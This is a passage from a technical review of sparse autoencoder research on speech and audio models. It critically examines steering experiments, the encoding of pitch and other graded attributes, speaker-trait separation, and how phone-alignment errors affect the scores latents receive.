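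These experiments test what information the code contains, since the classifier works directly on the latents and HuBERT never runs on the changed activations. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 follow-up to the codec study on accents, which has the same main title, tests how changing latents affects the model's output. The researchers trained SAEs on single frames from five codecs. For each pair of speaker groups, such as women and men or North American and British speakers, they selected the 30 latents most associated with each group. They changed each latent only in frames where it was already active, used the codec to turn the result back into sound, and estimated the speaker's gender, age or accent with separate classifiers.

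The weakest setting was a plain ablation that set the latents for both groups to zero. The estimated probability that women's recordings had a female speaker fell sharply in all five codecs. In three codecs, the classifier scored British recordings as much more American, although no American latents had been raised. The removed latents evidently contributed to these traits, but the accent result needs some caution because the score compares only the American and British classes. A classifier that tends to label any damaged recording "American" would produce the same change.

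### Steering a single latent

Koriagin and colleagues got the clearest results for single latents by steering three latents at layer 20 of CosyVoice3. They changed the latent at every speech position, both in the recording that sets the voice and in the newly generated speech, but not at the text positions. The averages below cover 40 voices reading 10 texts each.

| Latent's label | Measurement | Lowered | Baseline | Raised |
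|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter-like vocal events | Probability of laughter | not reported | 0.015 | 0.791 |
| Speaker-gender cues | Probability of a male speaker | 0.944 | 0.629 | 0.063 |
| Speech-rate variation | Duration of voiced speech | 10.57 s | 3.96 s | 2.75 s |

The effects are large, and raising the gender or speaking-rate latent has the opposite effect to lowering it. The gender latent also worked on both male and female voices. This is strong evidence that each decoder direction is sufficient to produce its effect, at least at the strengths used.

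Steering is much weaker evidence about when the latents are active than about how they affect the output. For laughter, the single latent that a classifier relied on most at the layer used for steering had an AUROC of only 0.695. The latent used for steering may be a different one, but a layer can contain a direction that produces laughter even if this classifier found no single latent that detects it well.

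The results also don't establish that each latent changes only one thing. Koriagin and colleagues write that the speaking-rate latent preserves the spoken content, but they give no word error rate. When voiced speech becomes 2.7 times as long, the words may be slower, or the model may have added or repeated some. It would be easy to measure laughter, gender and speaking rate for each latent. If the laughter latent left gender and speaking rate unchanged, the case for monosemanticity would be considerably stronger.

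Koriagin and colleagues used classifiers to find candidate latents, generated a few steered samples for each and scored the resulting audio. This is a sensible way to find useful controls, but the three latents were selected because they worked, so the share of latents with similarly clean effects could be high or very low.

It is also unclear how far these interventions push the model outside its normal range. The shift is $\alpha$ times a typical activation of the latent, with $\alpha$ as high as 60, but the paper doesn't specify how the typical value is computed. The average latent in this dictionary is active on about 0.3% of tokens. If the typical value is an average over all tokens, including zeros, then 60 times that value is only about a fifth of the latent's usual strength when active. If the average covers active tokens only, the shift is 60 times the usual strength, far beyond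 what the model encounters in ordinary speech. The model's response probably reflects how it normally uses the direction in the first case, but might not in the second.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* did find side effects when steering one emotion-related latent in IndexTTS2, another speech generator built on a language model. In comparisons of recordings with the same text and voice, average pitch rose from 168 to 191 Hz and energy rose by 16%, while duration didn't change significantly. In a separate test, raising the latent made the sound brighter, with more of its energy at high frequencies, and lowering it generally did the opposite.

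If pitch, loudness and brightness count as separate concepts, this latent affects three. But all three tend to rise together when a person speaks with more effort, so "vocal effort" might describe the latent better than any of them. Checking this would require recordings in which pitch and effort vary separately. Until then, we can call the latent emotion-related, as the researchers do, but we have little reason to call it a pitch latent.

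### Steering groups of latents, with random groups for comparison

To produce each emotion, the emotion researchers together steered the six latents with the highest selectivity scores for it. No latent was in the top six for more than one emotion. Steering even a single latent had a consistent effect for happiness, while steering more latents helped for anger and sadness.

They compared these groups with six random latents, and the result depended on the measure. The automatic measure was the cosine similarity between a speech-emotion model's representation of the steered speech and its average representation of real emotional recordings. For anger, it was 0.912 with the selected latents and 0.892 with the random ones. Six latents selected by the size of their activations, using the same pairs of emotional and neutral recordings, scored 0.822, worse than the random group. Either the random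 group happened to work well, or the measure is too crude to compare groups reliably.

Twenty listeners heard a much clearer difference. They rated how accurately the speech expressed the emotion from 0 to 5, and the selected latents averaged 3.22, compared with 1.82 for the random ones. This is good evidence that the selection procedure finds latents with relevant effects, and a good reason not to rely on the embedding score alone. However, a direction computed without an SAE, the average difference between emotional and neutral activations, scored 3.10. Since steering works nearly as well along a single direction that isn't claimed to be monosemantic, successful steering isn't a sign that the SAE has found the model's own units.

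The codec researchers also used a random group, for the codec Mimi. Besides removing latents, they set the target group's latents to $+\alpha$ and the original group's to $-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ up to 20. This often moved the classifiers' estimates in the intended direction, most reliably for gender. In three codecs, the estimated probability that the speaker was female rose to nearly 100% for men's recordings. Steering older speakers to sound younger worked in every codec, but the reverse was inconsistent, and in EnCodec young speakers never sounded older than they did without steering. A higher $\alpha$ sometimes weakened the effect.

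Random latents in Mimi had smaller effects on all the traits and almost none on gender. This comparison is not quite fair, because the selected latents are probably active much more often than the random ones. An average latent in this dictionary is active in about 1% of frames, so a random group of 30 has an average of 0.3 active latents per frame. The formula for choosing the selected latents, however, mostly rewards a large difference in the number of active frames. Since the intervention only changes latents that are already active, more active latents would change more of the recording even if they were no more specific to gender. Random latents with the same activity rates would be a better comparison.

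Another weakness of the selection formula is that it divides the number of active frames by the number of recordings rather than by their total length. If one group's recordings are longer, latents that respond to speech in general will appear to be associated with that group.

Steering the codec latents usually also increased the word error rate and lowered the predicted sound quality. The researchers conclude that the latents "do not fully isolate speaker traits from other speech information". This seems right, although the strength of the intervention may have caused part of the damage. TopK keeps the largest entries of the code, which are almost always positive, so the SAE's decoder never received a value of −20 in training.

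### Whisper's false speech detections

Whisper sometimes writes fluent text for recordings that contain no speech. It also estimates the probability that a recording has no speech. Aparin and colleagues counted a false detection when this estimate was below 0.5 for a recording of noise or other non-speech sounds. They trained a classifier to predict false detections from the latents and took the 100 latents with the largest weights. During transcription, they lowered the latents that predicted false detections by 1 and raised the rest of the 100 by 1.

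The rate of false detections, averaged over three datasets, fell from 0.37 to 0.11, while the word error rate on clean read speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. This is an impressive practical result, but the effect of steering the latents is slightly smaller than the figures suggest. The rate of 0.37 matches Whisper without an SAE. A separate comparison in the same paper shows that replacing the activations with unchanged SAE reconstructions already lowers the average to about 0.30, mostly because of one dataset. Measured from there, steering would reduce the rate by just over 60%, rather than the reported 70%.

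The effect depends on changing several latents together. Changing one latent instead of 100 at the same strength gave a rate of about 0.29, hardly different from the rate with the reconstructions alone. Tripling the strength lowered it only to about 0.25. Ten latents at triple strength lowered it to about 0.19, with a word error rate of 5.4%. There seems to be no single "false speech" latent, which is unsurprising, since rain, engines and distant chatter could each mislead Whisper in a different way.

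At triple strength, the 100 latents nearly eliminated false detections, but the word error rate rose to 98.4%. A rough calculation suggests that the shift was too large. In Whisper's sixth and seventh layers, speech and sound latents average roughly 0.5 to 2 when active, so a change of 1 is ordinary for one latent. However, only about 50 latents are active in a typical frame, and this intervention changes 100. If the decoder directions have length 1 and are roughly at right angles to each other, the sum of $n$ of them, each with a weight of 1, has length of about $\sqrt{n}$. That gives about 7 for the frame's own latents and 10 for the intervention. At triple strength, the intervention has length 30, more than four times that of the frame's own latents. Such activations did not occur in Whisper's training, so its output there is a poor guide to what the latents normally do.

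In their 2026 follow-up on Whisper's hallucinations, Aparin and colleagues scaled each change by the latent's average activation and needed fewer latents. They also defined hallucination more broadly, counting a recording if it passed either of two internal checks for speech. In Whisper small, steering 25 latents in the last encoder layer lowered the hallucination rate from 72.63% to 14.11%. In Whisper large-v3, steering ten latents in each of two layers lowered it from 86.88% to 27.33%. On clean English speech, the word error rate rose from 3.50% to 4.45% in the small model and from 2.11% to 3.70% in the large one.

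Steering these 25 latents seemed to affect little besides hallucinations in English, but it severely damaged Mandarin transcription. On one Mandarin test set, the small model's character error rate was 27% without an SAE, 36% on average with unchanged SAE reconstructions, and 93% with steering. The researchers attribute this partly to the SAE's training data, which contained no Chinese speech. That can explain the increase to 36%, but most of the damage came from changing the latents. They must affect something that Whisper needs for Mandarin, or steering them must push its Mandarin activations far outside the normal range.

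The first encoder layer is an even clearer example of why the target measure isn't enough. Steering there lowered the hallucination rate to 0.89%, the best result of all, but the word error rate on clean English speech was 124%. The error rate could exceed 100% because Whisper added words that nobody had said. The researchers had tuned the steering strength for the last layer and used it at every layer, but at layer 1 it stopped the model from transcribing properly.

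The follow-up also compared adding a fixed amount to each latent with multiplying its value. When only a few latents were changed, adding reduced hallucinations more, because it can switch on an inactive latent, which multiplication leaves at zero. Part of the benefit therefore comes from using decoder directions in frames where the encoder had left the latents off. This helps repair Whisper, but it makes the result even less informative about whether the latents are active on the right sounds. Multiplication or ablation tests that better, because the size of the change depends on the latent's own activity.

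### Training groups of latents to separate

Ordinary SAE training does not reward keeping the words and the voice in different latents. Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026) added training objectives that do, in *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 5,120 latents on WavLM and another speech model, SPEAR, and assigned every latent to either a linguistic or a paralinguistic group. The linguistic group was trained to support phone recognition, and the paralinguistic group to support the recognition of speakers, emotions, pitch and loudness. They also trained classifiers, called adversaries, to recover the wrong kind of information from each group, and trained the SAE to make these classifiers fail.

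On SPEAR with audiobook recordings, classifiers trained afterwards identified which of 251 speakers was talking with 99.8% accuracy from the paralinguistic group and 6.2% from the linguistic group. The phone error rate was 99.6% for the paralinguistic group and 10.0% for the linguistic group. Without the adversaries, classifiers still identified speakers from the linguistic group with 99.8% accuracy, so sparsity and supervising each group on its own tasks weren't enough to separate the two kinds of information.

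Guta and colleagues then exchanged groups of latents within 250 pairs of recordings by different speakers. This design is good because it measures both the intended change and what should stay the same. When they replaced a recording's paralinguistic latents with those of another speaker, a classifier recognised the new speaker in 98% of cases, and over 99% of the original phones remained. When they replaced the linguistic latents instead, 94% of the phones changed, and the classifier still recognised the original speaker in 96% of cases. Another advantage is that swapped values come from real speech, so each latent stays within its usual range, although the combination may be unusual. However, the classifiers worked on the reconstructed activations, and the researchers did not turn the results back into sound.

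Separating the latents raised the reconstruction error on SPEAR from 0.066 to 0.179, and the separation is incomplete. When Guta and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on podcasts, the linguistic group could still be used to pick the correct speaker out of 700 for 20.7% of recordings, where guessing would give 0.14%. The results also concern whole groups, which in this version contain 4,096 linguistic and 1,024 paralinguistic latents. Nothing in the training prevents a single linguistic latent from responding to both [p] and [g], because such a latent can help with phone recognition without revealing who is speaking.

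## Pitch, loudness, voice quality and other attributes that vary by degree

The tests so far mostly check whether a concept is present. This works for laughter or the sound [b], but poorly for attributes that vary by degree, such as pitch, loudness, speaking rate or breathiness, because voiced speech always has some pitch and some loudness.

### Two ways to encode pitch

Suppose a speaker's pitch varies over one octave, from 100 to 200 Hz, and spends equal time in each of the octave's twelve semitones. (A semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys, a rise in frequency of about 6%.) One SAE might encode this pitch $f$ with a single latent, whose value rises by 1 with every semitone:

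$$z = 1 + 12 \log_2 \frac{f}{100}$$

Another SAE might use twelve latents, the first active only between 100 and 106 Hz, the second between 106 and 112 Hz, and so on up to 200 Hz. Covering a graded attribute with many narrow latents is called tiling. In both codes, the latents are inactive in unvoiced frames.

| Test | Single latent | Each of the twelve latents |
|---|---|---|
| Precision for one semitone | 0.08 | 1 for its own semitone |
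| Recall for that semitone | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with pitch in semitones | 1 | Between −0.48 and 0.48 |

The single latent is active on every voiced frame, so a presence test won't identify it as a pitch latent. If the list of concepts includes "voiced", the latent gets a perfect score for that concept, and the label doesn't show that the latent's value gives the exact pitch. Each of the twelve latents passes easily if the list includes semitones. Yet the single latent is the simpler match to the concept "pitch", since each of the twelve only indicates whether the pitch is in its own narrow band.

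Trying many thresholds, as Aparin and colleagues did in their search for whispering and laughter, helps only a little. With a threshold of 7, the single latent becomes a perfect detector of the upper half of the octave. It would then be labelled "high pitch", although it distinguishes 110 from 120 Hz just as well. By contrast, completeness, the measure from the study of singing voices, is higher for the single latent. In a dictionary of 6,144 latents, pitch would score 1 with the single latent and about 0.7 with the twelve.

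### Matching the test to the code

The natural test for a single latent is a response curve, which plots the latent's average value against measured pitch. A correlation summarises the curve in one number, and a rank correlation is safer if the curve bends. The calculation should use only voiced frames, because some pitch trackers output 0 Hz for unvoiced ones. If half of all frames are unvoiced, including these zeros gives a latent that only detects voicing a correlation of 0.96 with pitch. The test also needs recordings in which pitch and loudness vary separately, because people tend to raise both together.

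For the twelve latents, correlation is close to useless. The two in the middle of the octave have correlations of about 0.04 in absolute value, although each responds to pitch and nothing else. The same plot is still useful, but one should now look for a single peak and measure how wide it is. Neuroscientists call this a tuning curve. To find out whether the latents encode pitch together, one can estimate the pitch from all of them at once, for example with a weighted average:

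$$\hat s = \frac{\sum_j z_j s_j}{\sum_j z_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is the pitch, in semitones, at which latent $j$ peaks. With twelve sharp bands, the typical error is about 0.3 semitones. The error can be smaller if neighbouring bands overlap, because the relative activations of two latents can be used to estimate where the pitch lies between their peaks. A large enough set of unrelated latents can also predict pitch, so a fair test compares the result with that of the same number of random latents, on speakers whose data were not used to choose the peaks.

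Researchers can also measure a response curve by steering. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* did this for brightness, using settings from −60 to +60 and measuring the spectral centroid, the average frequency of the sound's energy. Such a curve describes the decoder direction, not how the latent's value behaves in ordinary speech. Adding larger multiples of any direction tends to change the output gradually, even if the latent normally works like a switch. The same limitation applies to the speaking-rate latent in CosyVoice3.

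### Why training may favour tiling

Whether tiling is worthwhile for an SAE depends on how the speech model represents the attribute. If the model represents pitch as a distance along one direction, one latent can reconstruct it perfectly and more latents add nothing. More latents can help if the attribute's values lie on a curve or surface that bends through several dimensions. A curve or surface on which a model places the values of one attribute is called a feature manifold. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses a circle as its simplest example.

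A ReLU SAE trained with an L1 penalty can reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions with only four latents, pointing right, up, left and down. But SAEs with 8 and 24 latents reached a slightly lower loss by making each latent active on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the dozens.

Adding latents can reduce the L1 penalty. With four latents, a point at 45° needs two latents at 0.71 each, so the L1 penalty applies to a total of 1.41. A latent that points directly at 45° can reconstruct the point alone with a value of 1. The table gives averages over the whole circle for evenly spaced latents. The last column is relevant to TopK, which has no L1 penalty.

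| Latents | Average sum of active values, for exact reconstruction | Variance missed if only one latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.6% |

With 24 latents, a TopK SAE could therefore reconstruct the circle almost perfectly with one active latent instead of two, and use the second active latent to represent something else in the frame.

This also affects what the rest of the dictionary can learn. Michaud and colleagues write the expected loss as $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$, where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is present and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when $n_i$ latents are allocated to it. Suppose pitch is present in half of all frames and sneezing in one in 10,000. An extra pitch latent that lowers the loss on voiced frames by only 0.001 reduces the expected loss by 0.0005. A first sneezing latent that lowers the loss on sneezes by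 0.9 reduces it by only 0.00009, so training should favour the pitch latent. In one of their simulations, a single common manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

However, the tiling disappeared when Michaud and colleagues varied the toy data points in length, from 0.5 to 2, as well as direction. The loss then stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each side of zero, probably because the encoder's threshold is fixed. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.97 responds only to points within 15° of its direction. At length 2, it responds to points up to 61° away, and at length 0.5 it responds to none. Michaud and colleagues consider varying length more realistic, and call this probably the strongest argument against their concern.

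The argument is less reassuring for TopK, which compares latents with one another and can pick the closest direction at any length. The toy experiments didn't include TopK SAEs. Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowded decoder directions in SAEs for a language model and an image model, but the ambiguous results leave open whether real SAEs tile on a large scale. They didn't study speech, so we don't know how HuBERT or Whisper arrange pitch or which of these cases applies.

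### Ages, temperatures and years in a language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this question in the language model Llama-3.1-8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They collected activations for nine attributes with a natural order or shape, including age, temperature, colour, year and the formality of a text. For age, they used the sentence "They are {age} years old" with 99 different ages. They then analysed five types of SAE, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents.

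They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a fixed group of latents, no more than the manifold has dimensions, reconstructs the whole manifold. In shattering, different latents cover different regions and are rarely active together. In dilution, many latents with overlapping regions are active at once, and no small group can reconstruct the manifold. Our single pitch latent is an example of capture, and the twelve semitone latents are an example of shattering.

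To test how the SAEs represent these attributes, Bhalla and colleagues added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Averaged over attributes and SAEs, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's dimension, so the SAEs had not captured the manifold compactly. The tuning curves showed latents with smooth peaks over limited ranges. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the SAEs mostly dilute these attributes.

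Some latents for calendar years were active on every year with the same final digit, while others carried information about the decade. The first kind would fail a test for a single peak and be counted as polysemantic. The same could happen to a latent that responded to one musical note in every octave. But the latents for years may be responding to the written digit itself, and pitch in speech has no such digits, so the result may not apply to pitch.

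Tiling also makes steering harder. In the example with twelve latents, raising the latent for 200 Hz in a frame at 100 Hz produces an activation with two pitches at once, which the speech model has probably never encountered. Raising the pitch properly would require lowering one latent while raising its neighbour. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering a single latent often works badly.

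To read tiled latents together, a researcher first has to find them. Similar decoder directions were a poor guide, because latents for distant parts of a manifold can point in very different directions. Statistics on which latents are active together unusually often or unusually rarely separated the groups for colour, temperature and weekdays much better. This comparison used only three latents per attribute, so it is more a demonstration than a test. Bhalla and colleagues didn't study speech either, but their methods need only a labelled continuous quantity, and pitch trackers provide one for every voiced frame.

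### Correlations in audio language models

There is little direct evidence from speech. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) trained TopK SAEs on late layers of four language models that accept audio. The models had to decide whether a clip was a question or a statement, or which emotion the speaker expressed. For each model and pair of answers, Peng and Nuchged selected the three latents with the largest estimated influence on the answer and correlated them with six measurements of the clip's pitch, duration and energy.

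On one set of acted emotional speech, the top latents in two of the models correlated with energy at 0.51 to 0.73 in absolute value. For questions and statements, the correlation with pitch slope was only about 0.3. Peng and Nuchged call the correlations descriptive because they chose the measurements by hand and didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

The mix of clips is a bigger problem than chance. Each emotion test combines two groups, such as angry and neutral, and angry speech is usually louder. If the groups were equally large and their average energy differed by two within-group standard deviations, a latent that is on for angry clips and off for neutral ones would have a correlation of 0.71 with energy, even though it doesn't track energy within either group. Computing the correlation separately within each group would remove this effect.

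The question latents seem to work this way. Their values formed two clear clusters, one for questions and one for statements, even though they correlated only weakly with pitch slope. Peng and Nuchged infer that the latents respond to a more complex cue than slope alone. They measured these latents at the point where the model is about to answer, so it isn't surprising that the values are close to a decision between question and statement. Earlier layers would be a better place to look for latents that follow pitch itself.

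### Pitch, loudness and timbre in audio codecs

*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* covers attributes that vary by degree most directly, though its 31 hours of audio are choral music, singing, drums, guitar and piano. The study trained SAEs on the compressed representations of three audio models, including the codecs EnCodec and WavTokenizer. It measured pitch, loudness and spectral centroid (a rough measure of timbre), and divided pitch into 66 bins, one for each note, and the other two into 20 bins each. A linear classifier then predicted the bin from all the latents.

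Pitch was the easiest to predict, with an accuracy of 75% to 87%. Loudness reached 56% to 63% in EnCodec and 17% to 49% in the other two models, and timbre reached 17% to 46%. These figures are hard to compare because a prediction one bin off lowers accuracy as much as one at the other end of the scale. A classifier whose loudness predictions were always one bin off would score zero, even though each error would be only a twentieth of the range. The average size of the error would be more informative. The study also gives no accuracy for the same classifier on the original representations, so we can't tell what the SAE contributes.

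Nor does high accuracy show which kind of code the SAE learned. A classifier can easily read 66 notes from 66 tiled latents, but it can also read them from one graded latent. If the latent's value $z$ rises by 1 with every note, the classifier can give note $k$ the score

$$kz - \frac{k^2}{2} = \frac{z^2}{2} - \frac{(z-k)^2}{2}$$

which is highest for the note closest to $z$. The classifier's weights would distinguish the two codes. For a graded latent, the weights rise steadily from low notes to high ones, while for a tiled latent they peak at one note. The study trained these weights and used them to steer the audio, but it doesn't report their shape.

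In a steering example with EnCodec, the study added the weights for a chosen note, loudness or brightness to the latents. It reports that this changed the chosen attribute and left the others mostly the same. Each edit changes many latents at once, so it isn't evidence about single latents.

Aparin and colleagues also trained SAEs on EnCodec, but left out the results because the code "was not sufficiently sparse", and gave no figures. Since BatchTopK lets the researcher choose the sparsity, they may mean that good reconstruction required too many active latents. The music study accepted much denser codes, with 55% to 95% of latents inactive on average in its EnCodec SAEs. Even at 95%, a dictionary of 2,048 latents has about 100 active at a time, and one of 16,384 has about 800, compared with 50 in the SAEs for HuBERT and Whisper. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via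 Sparse Autoencoders* avoided the problem by using TopK on EnCodec, which guarantees sparsity but doesn't ensure that the latents are good.

It makes sense that a codec would be hard to describe sparsely, because it has to preserve pitch, loudness and timbre at every moment to reproduce the sound. A speech recogniser can discard much of this detail. Aparin and colleagues reasonably dropped EnCodec from their study of readable latents, and were open about it, but their generally positive results therefore don't cover a model in which graded attributes probably matter a great deal. The music study found loudness easiest to predict in EnCodec.

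### Do sparse latents suit voices?

Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LISE*, argue that SAEs are the wrong tool for describing speakers. Language has thousands of separate words and topics, so a long list of mostly inactive latents suits it. Listeners, by contrast, describe voices with a few dozen terms (earlier studies used 24 and 44), and the qualities these terms describe vary by degree. For example, a voice can be anywhere between "dark" and "bright".

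Their alternative describes a speaker's embedding $e$, the vector that a speaker-recognition model computes from recordings of that person, as a sum of 35 components:

$$e \approx Wc, \qquad c \geq 0$$

The columns of $W$ are the components, and the weights in $c$ indicate how much of each one a voice has. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the components roughly at right angles, with no sparsity penalty. Wu and colleagues fitted the components to 5,994 speakers and compared them with two other codes, one from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, and one with 512 entries, each either 0 or 1.

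The listening test used speakers ranked on each component. Participants heard the three highest-ranked and three lowest-ranked speakers, and were told which group each voice belonged to. They then assigned new voices, taken from the next three speakers at either end, to one of the two groups. Each method had 25 listeners, who made 95 judgements each. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Code | Correct judgements | Components with at least 70% correct |
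|---|---|---|
| LISE, 35 components | 83.9% | 32 |
| PCA, 35 components | 59.1% | 4 |
| Binary code, 35 of 512 entries | 49.0% | 0 |

The LISE components correspond to differences that people can hear, since all the listeners scored above 73%. The components also preserve most of the information needed to recognise speakers. With one of the two embedding models, the error rate rose from 2.30% to 3.08%.

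The case against SAEs is much weaker, because Wu and colleagues didn't test one. For the binary code, they reimplemented earlier work on speaker encoders that produce only zeros and ones, using the same embeddings. An SAE's latents can take any positive value, so they can represent degrees. In this respect an SAE is closer to LISE than to the binary code, since SAEs and LISE both add up directions with non-negative weights. LISE differs from an SAE mainly in having far fewer components and not forcing most of them to zero.

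Participants also heard only 35 of the 512 binary entries. Wu and colleagues chose those whose removal most damaged speaker recognition, which may not be the easiest to hear. The way they picked voices also put the binary entries at a disadvantage. On a continuous scale, the top six of 5,994 speakers are more than three standard deviations above the average if the weights follow a normal distribution. On a binary entry, many speakers may tie at 1, so the "highest" voices can be ordinary. If an entry divided people into higher and lower voices at the median, typical members of the two groups would differ by only about 1.6 standard deviations.

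The PCA result also weakens the argument about continuity. PCA components are continuous and few, and the test used their extremes too, yet listeners did only slightly better than guessing. Something else must explain much of LISE's success. Wu and colleagues credit the non-negative weights, which prevent components from cancelling each other out. Orthogonality may also help, as it did in the study of sparse speaker representations.

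A high score also doesn't mean that a component stands for one characteristic. Listeners described the highest-scoring components as "Slower-paced female", "Young female, rapid tempo" and "Bright youthful female". If the highest-ranked voices on all three are women and the lowest-ranked are men, a listener can get nearly every answer right from the speaker's sex alone, and pace or brightness might add nothing. Choosing all the voices for a component from speakers of the same sex would test this.

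The test also uses only the ends of each scale, although the argument is about degree. A better test would play listeners two voices from the middle of the range, ask which is breathier or brighter, and check whether their answers agree with the order of the component's weights. The objection is still untested, but applying the same procedure to a latent from an ordinary SAE trained on these embeddings would test it.

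## Frames, phone boundaries and the influence of neighbouring sounds

In continuous speech, sounds run into each other, and models divide time into equal frames regardless of where the sounds meet. This makes phonemes harder to test than they seem, even though a phoneme, unlike pitch or loudness, should be either present in a frame or absent. A latent may seem not to match its phoneme label because the label is wrong or because the latent responds to a neighbouring sound.

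### Sounds that overlap

Speakers start preparing each sound before they finish the last one, which phoneticians call coarticulation. In "soon", many speakers round their lips during the [s], which makes the hiss lower than in "seen". In "man", air usually flows through the nose during the vowel. A latent for lip rounding could reasonably be active on the [s] of "soon", but a test based on phonological labels would count this as an error because they list [s] as unrounded.

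There is often no exact boundary between one speech sound and the next. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that even experienced transcribers sometimes disagree about boundaries. Labelling one hour of speech can take a phonetician 40 to 100 hours. Some phonemes also consist of several sounds. The stop [b], for example, has a nearly silent closure followed by a burst. A latent for the burst misses much of the [b], while a latent for the closure may also be active on [p], [t] and pauses. TIMIT labels closures and releases separately, so it can show what each latent responds to, whereas a pronouncing dictionary has only one symbol for the whole stop.

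A phone usually lasts only a few frames. *Beyond Deep Learning* (2026) reports that phone boundaries are usually 50 to 100 ms apart. An 80 ms phone is as long as four 20 ms frames, but unless it starts exactly at a frame edge, it fills only three and shares two more with neighbouring phones. With CosyVoice3's 40 ms tokens, the same misaligned phone fills only one token and shares two.

### How boundary errors affect a perfect latent

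If a latent is active on exactly the four frames of an 80 ms phone, but the aligner places the phone one frame too late, only three of the four active frames have the right label, so precision and recall both fall to 0.75. With 40 ms tokens, the same phone spans two tokens, and a shift of one token reduces both scores to 0.5, so the latent no longer passes the majority rule.

Real errors vary in size and direction. If an aligner makes phones neither longer nor shorter on average, a perfect latent has an expected precision of about

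$$\text{precision} \approx 1 - \frac{e}{D}$$

where $e$ is the mean absolute boundary error and $D$ the average length of the phone. Recall falls by the same amount. The formula slightly exaggerates the loss if some errors are longer than the phone itself.

Aparin and colleagues used the Montreal Forced Aligner for their phoneme labels. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026), in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, compared the boundaries from its current version with hand-corrected ones. The mean error was 12.1 ms on TIMIT and 13.9 ms on Buckeye, a collection of conversations. McAuliffe and colleagues develop the aligner themselves, but Chu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FA-Bench*, found similar errors of 11.6 and 15.3 ms. When they added noise, music, other voices or room echo, the mean errors rose to 17.0 and 26.1 ms.

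| Length of phone | Perfect latent's precision, read speech (12.1 ms error) | Degraded conversation (26.1 ms error) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 80 ms | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 160 ms | 0.92 | 0.84 |

A measured precision of 0.85 for a short consonant in an audiobook may therefore be close to the best possible score. With the same score for a long vowel, more of the shortfall could come from real errors by the latent. A single cut-off for all phonemes, such as 0.9, would reject perfect latents for short sounds.

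The errors also vary widely around the average. On TIMIT, McAuliffe and colleagues found that 62% of boundaries were within 10 ms of the hand-corrected ones, but 16% were off by more than 25 ms, which is more than a frame. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) tested the same aligner on telephone conversations. It placed 64% of word boundaries within 20 ms, but a few large errors raised the mean error to 36.5 ms. The aligner produces quality measurements for every utterance, so researchers can find and remove many of the worst cases before they count frames.

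Some evaluations of aligners count a boundary as correct if it is off by no more than 20 ms, a convention that *The Mason-Alberta Phonetic Segmenter* (2023) criticises. An aligner that placed every boundary 19 ms late would get a perfect score, but its labels would lower the measured precision of a latent that fires exactly during an 80 ms phone from 100% to about 76%.

Wrong labels may do more damage than wrong boundaries. An aligner takes its phonemes from a dictionary, but Chu and colleagues report that 58.7% of the words in Buckeye differ from their standard pronunciation. For example, most Americans pronounce the "t" in "water" as a quick voiced tap. A latent that responds to this tap would be counted as wrong under the dictionary's labels, even though it matches the sound. Even when given the right words, the Montreal aligner produced phones with an error rate of 26.1% against Buckeye's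 hand transcription and 34.8% against TIMIT's, though part of the TIMIT figure arises only because TIMIT labels closures separately.

Testing only the central frame of each phone avoids most boundary errors. The central frame of an 80 ms phone falls in a neighbouring phone only if both boundaries are off in the same direction, by more than 40 ms on average. But this test can't detect a latent that stays active too long, so it works best as a supplement to the count over all frames.

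### Neighbouring phones in a single frame

A Transformer's activation for one frame may also contain information about the sounds before and after it, a difficulty that better labels would not remove.

Models don't use all of this context equally. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (2025) distinguishes the context a model has access to from the context that affects its output. One way to measure the context that affects the output is to remove distant frames and check whether the output changes. By this measure, HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 use relatively short contexts, shorter than models trained with labels to predict phones. Robertson and Dunbar (2023), in *Bigger is not Always Better*, controlled the context directly in a model that learns by contrastive predictive coding. Its activations distinguished phones best with about 40 ms of preceding context, and substantially worse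 beyond about 320 ms. Both results suggest that neighbouring phones are the main concern, rather than distant words.

In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) examined how a frame represents its neighbours. They extended their earlier phonological vector arithmetic, with the same sets of four phones, to the large versions of HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, this time using only the central frame of each phone. The arithmetic worked about as well on these single frames as on averages over whole phones, and often better.

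They then tested whether the arithmetic also recovered a phone from frames elsewhere in the sequence. In WavLM, the success rate was consistently high for frames inside the phone, lower for frames in the phones next to it, and close to zero two phones away. HuBERT showed a similar pattern in English but a weaker one in other languages. With standard descriptions of the sound spectrum, the arithmetic succeeded only near the centre of the phone, so coarticulation in the audio probably can't explain the whole effect.

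To find out how the model keeps the positions apart, Choi and colleagues computed a separate vector for each position. For the voicing of the previous phone, it is

$$v_{\text{voicing}}^{-1} = \operatorname{mean}(r \mid \text{previous phone voiced}) - \operatorname{mean}(r \mid \text{previous phone voiceless})$$

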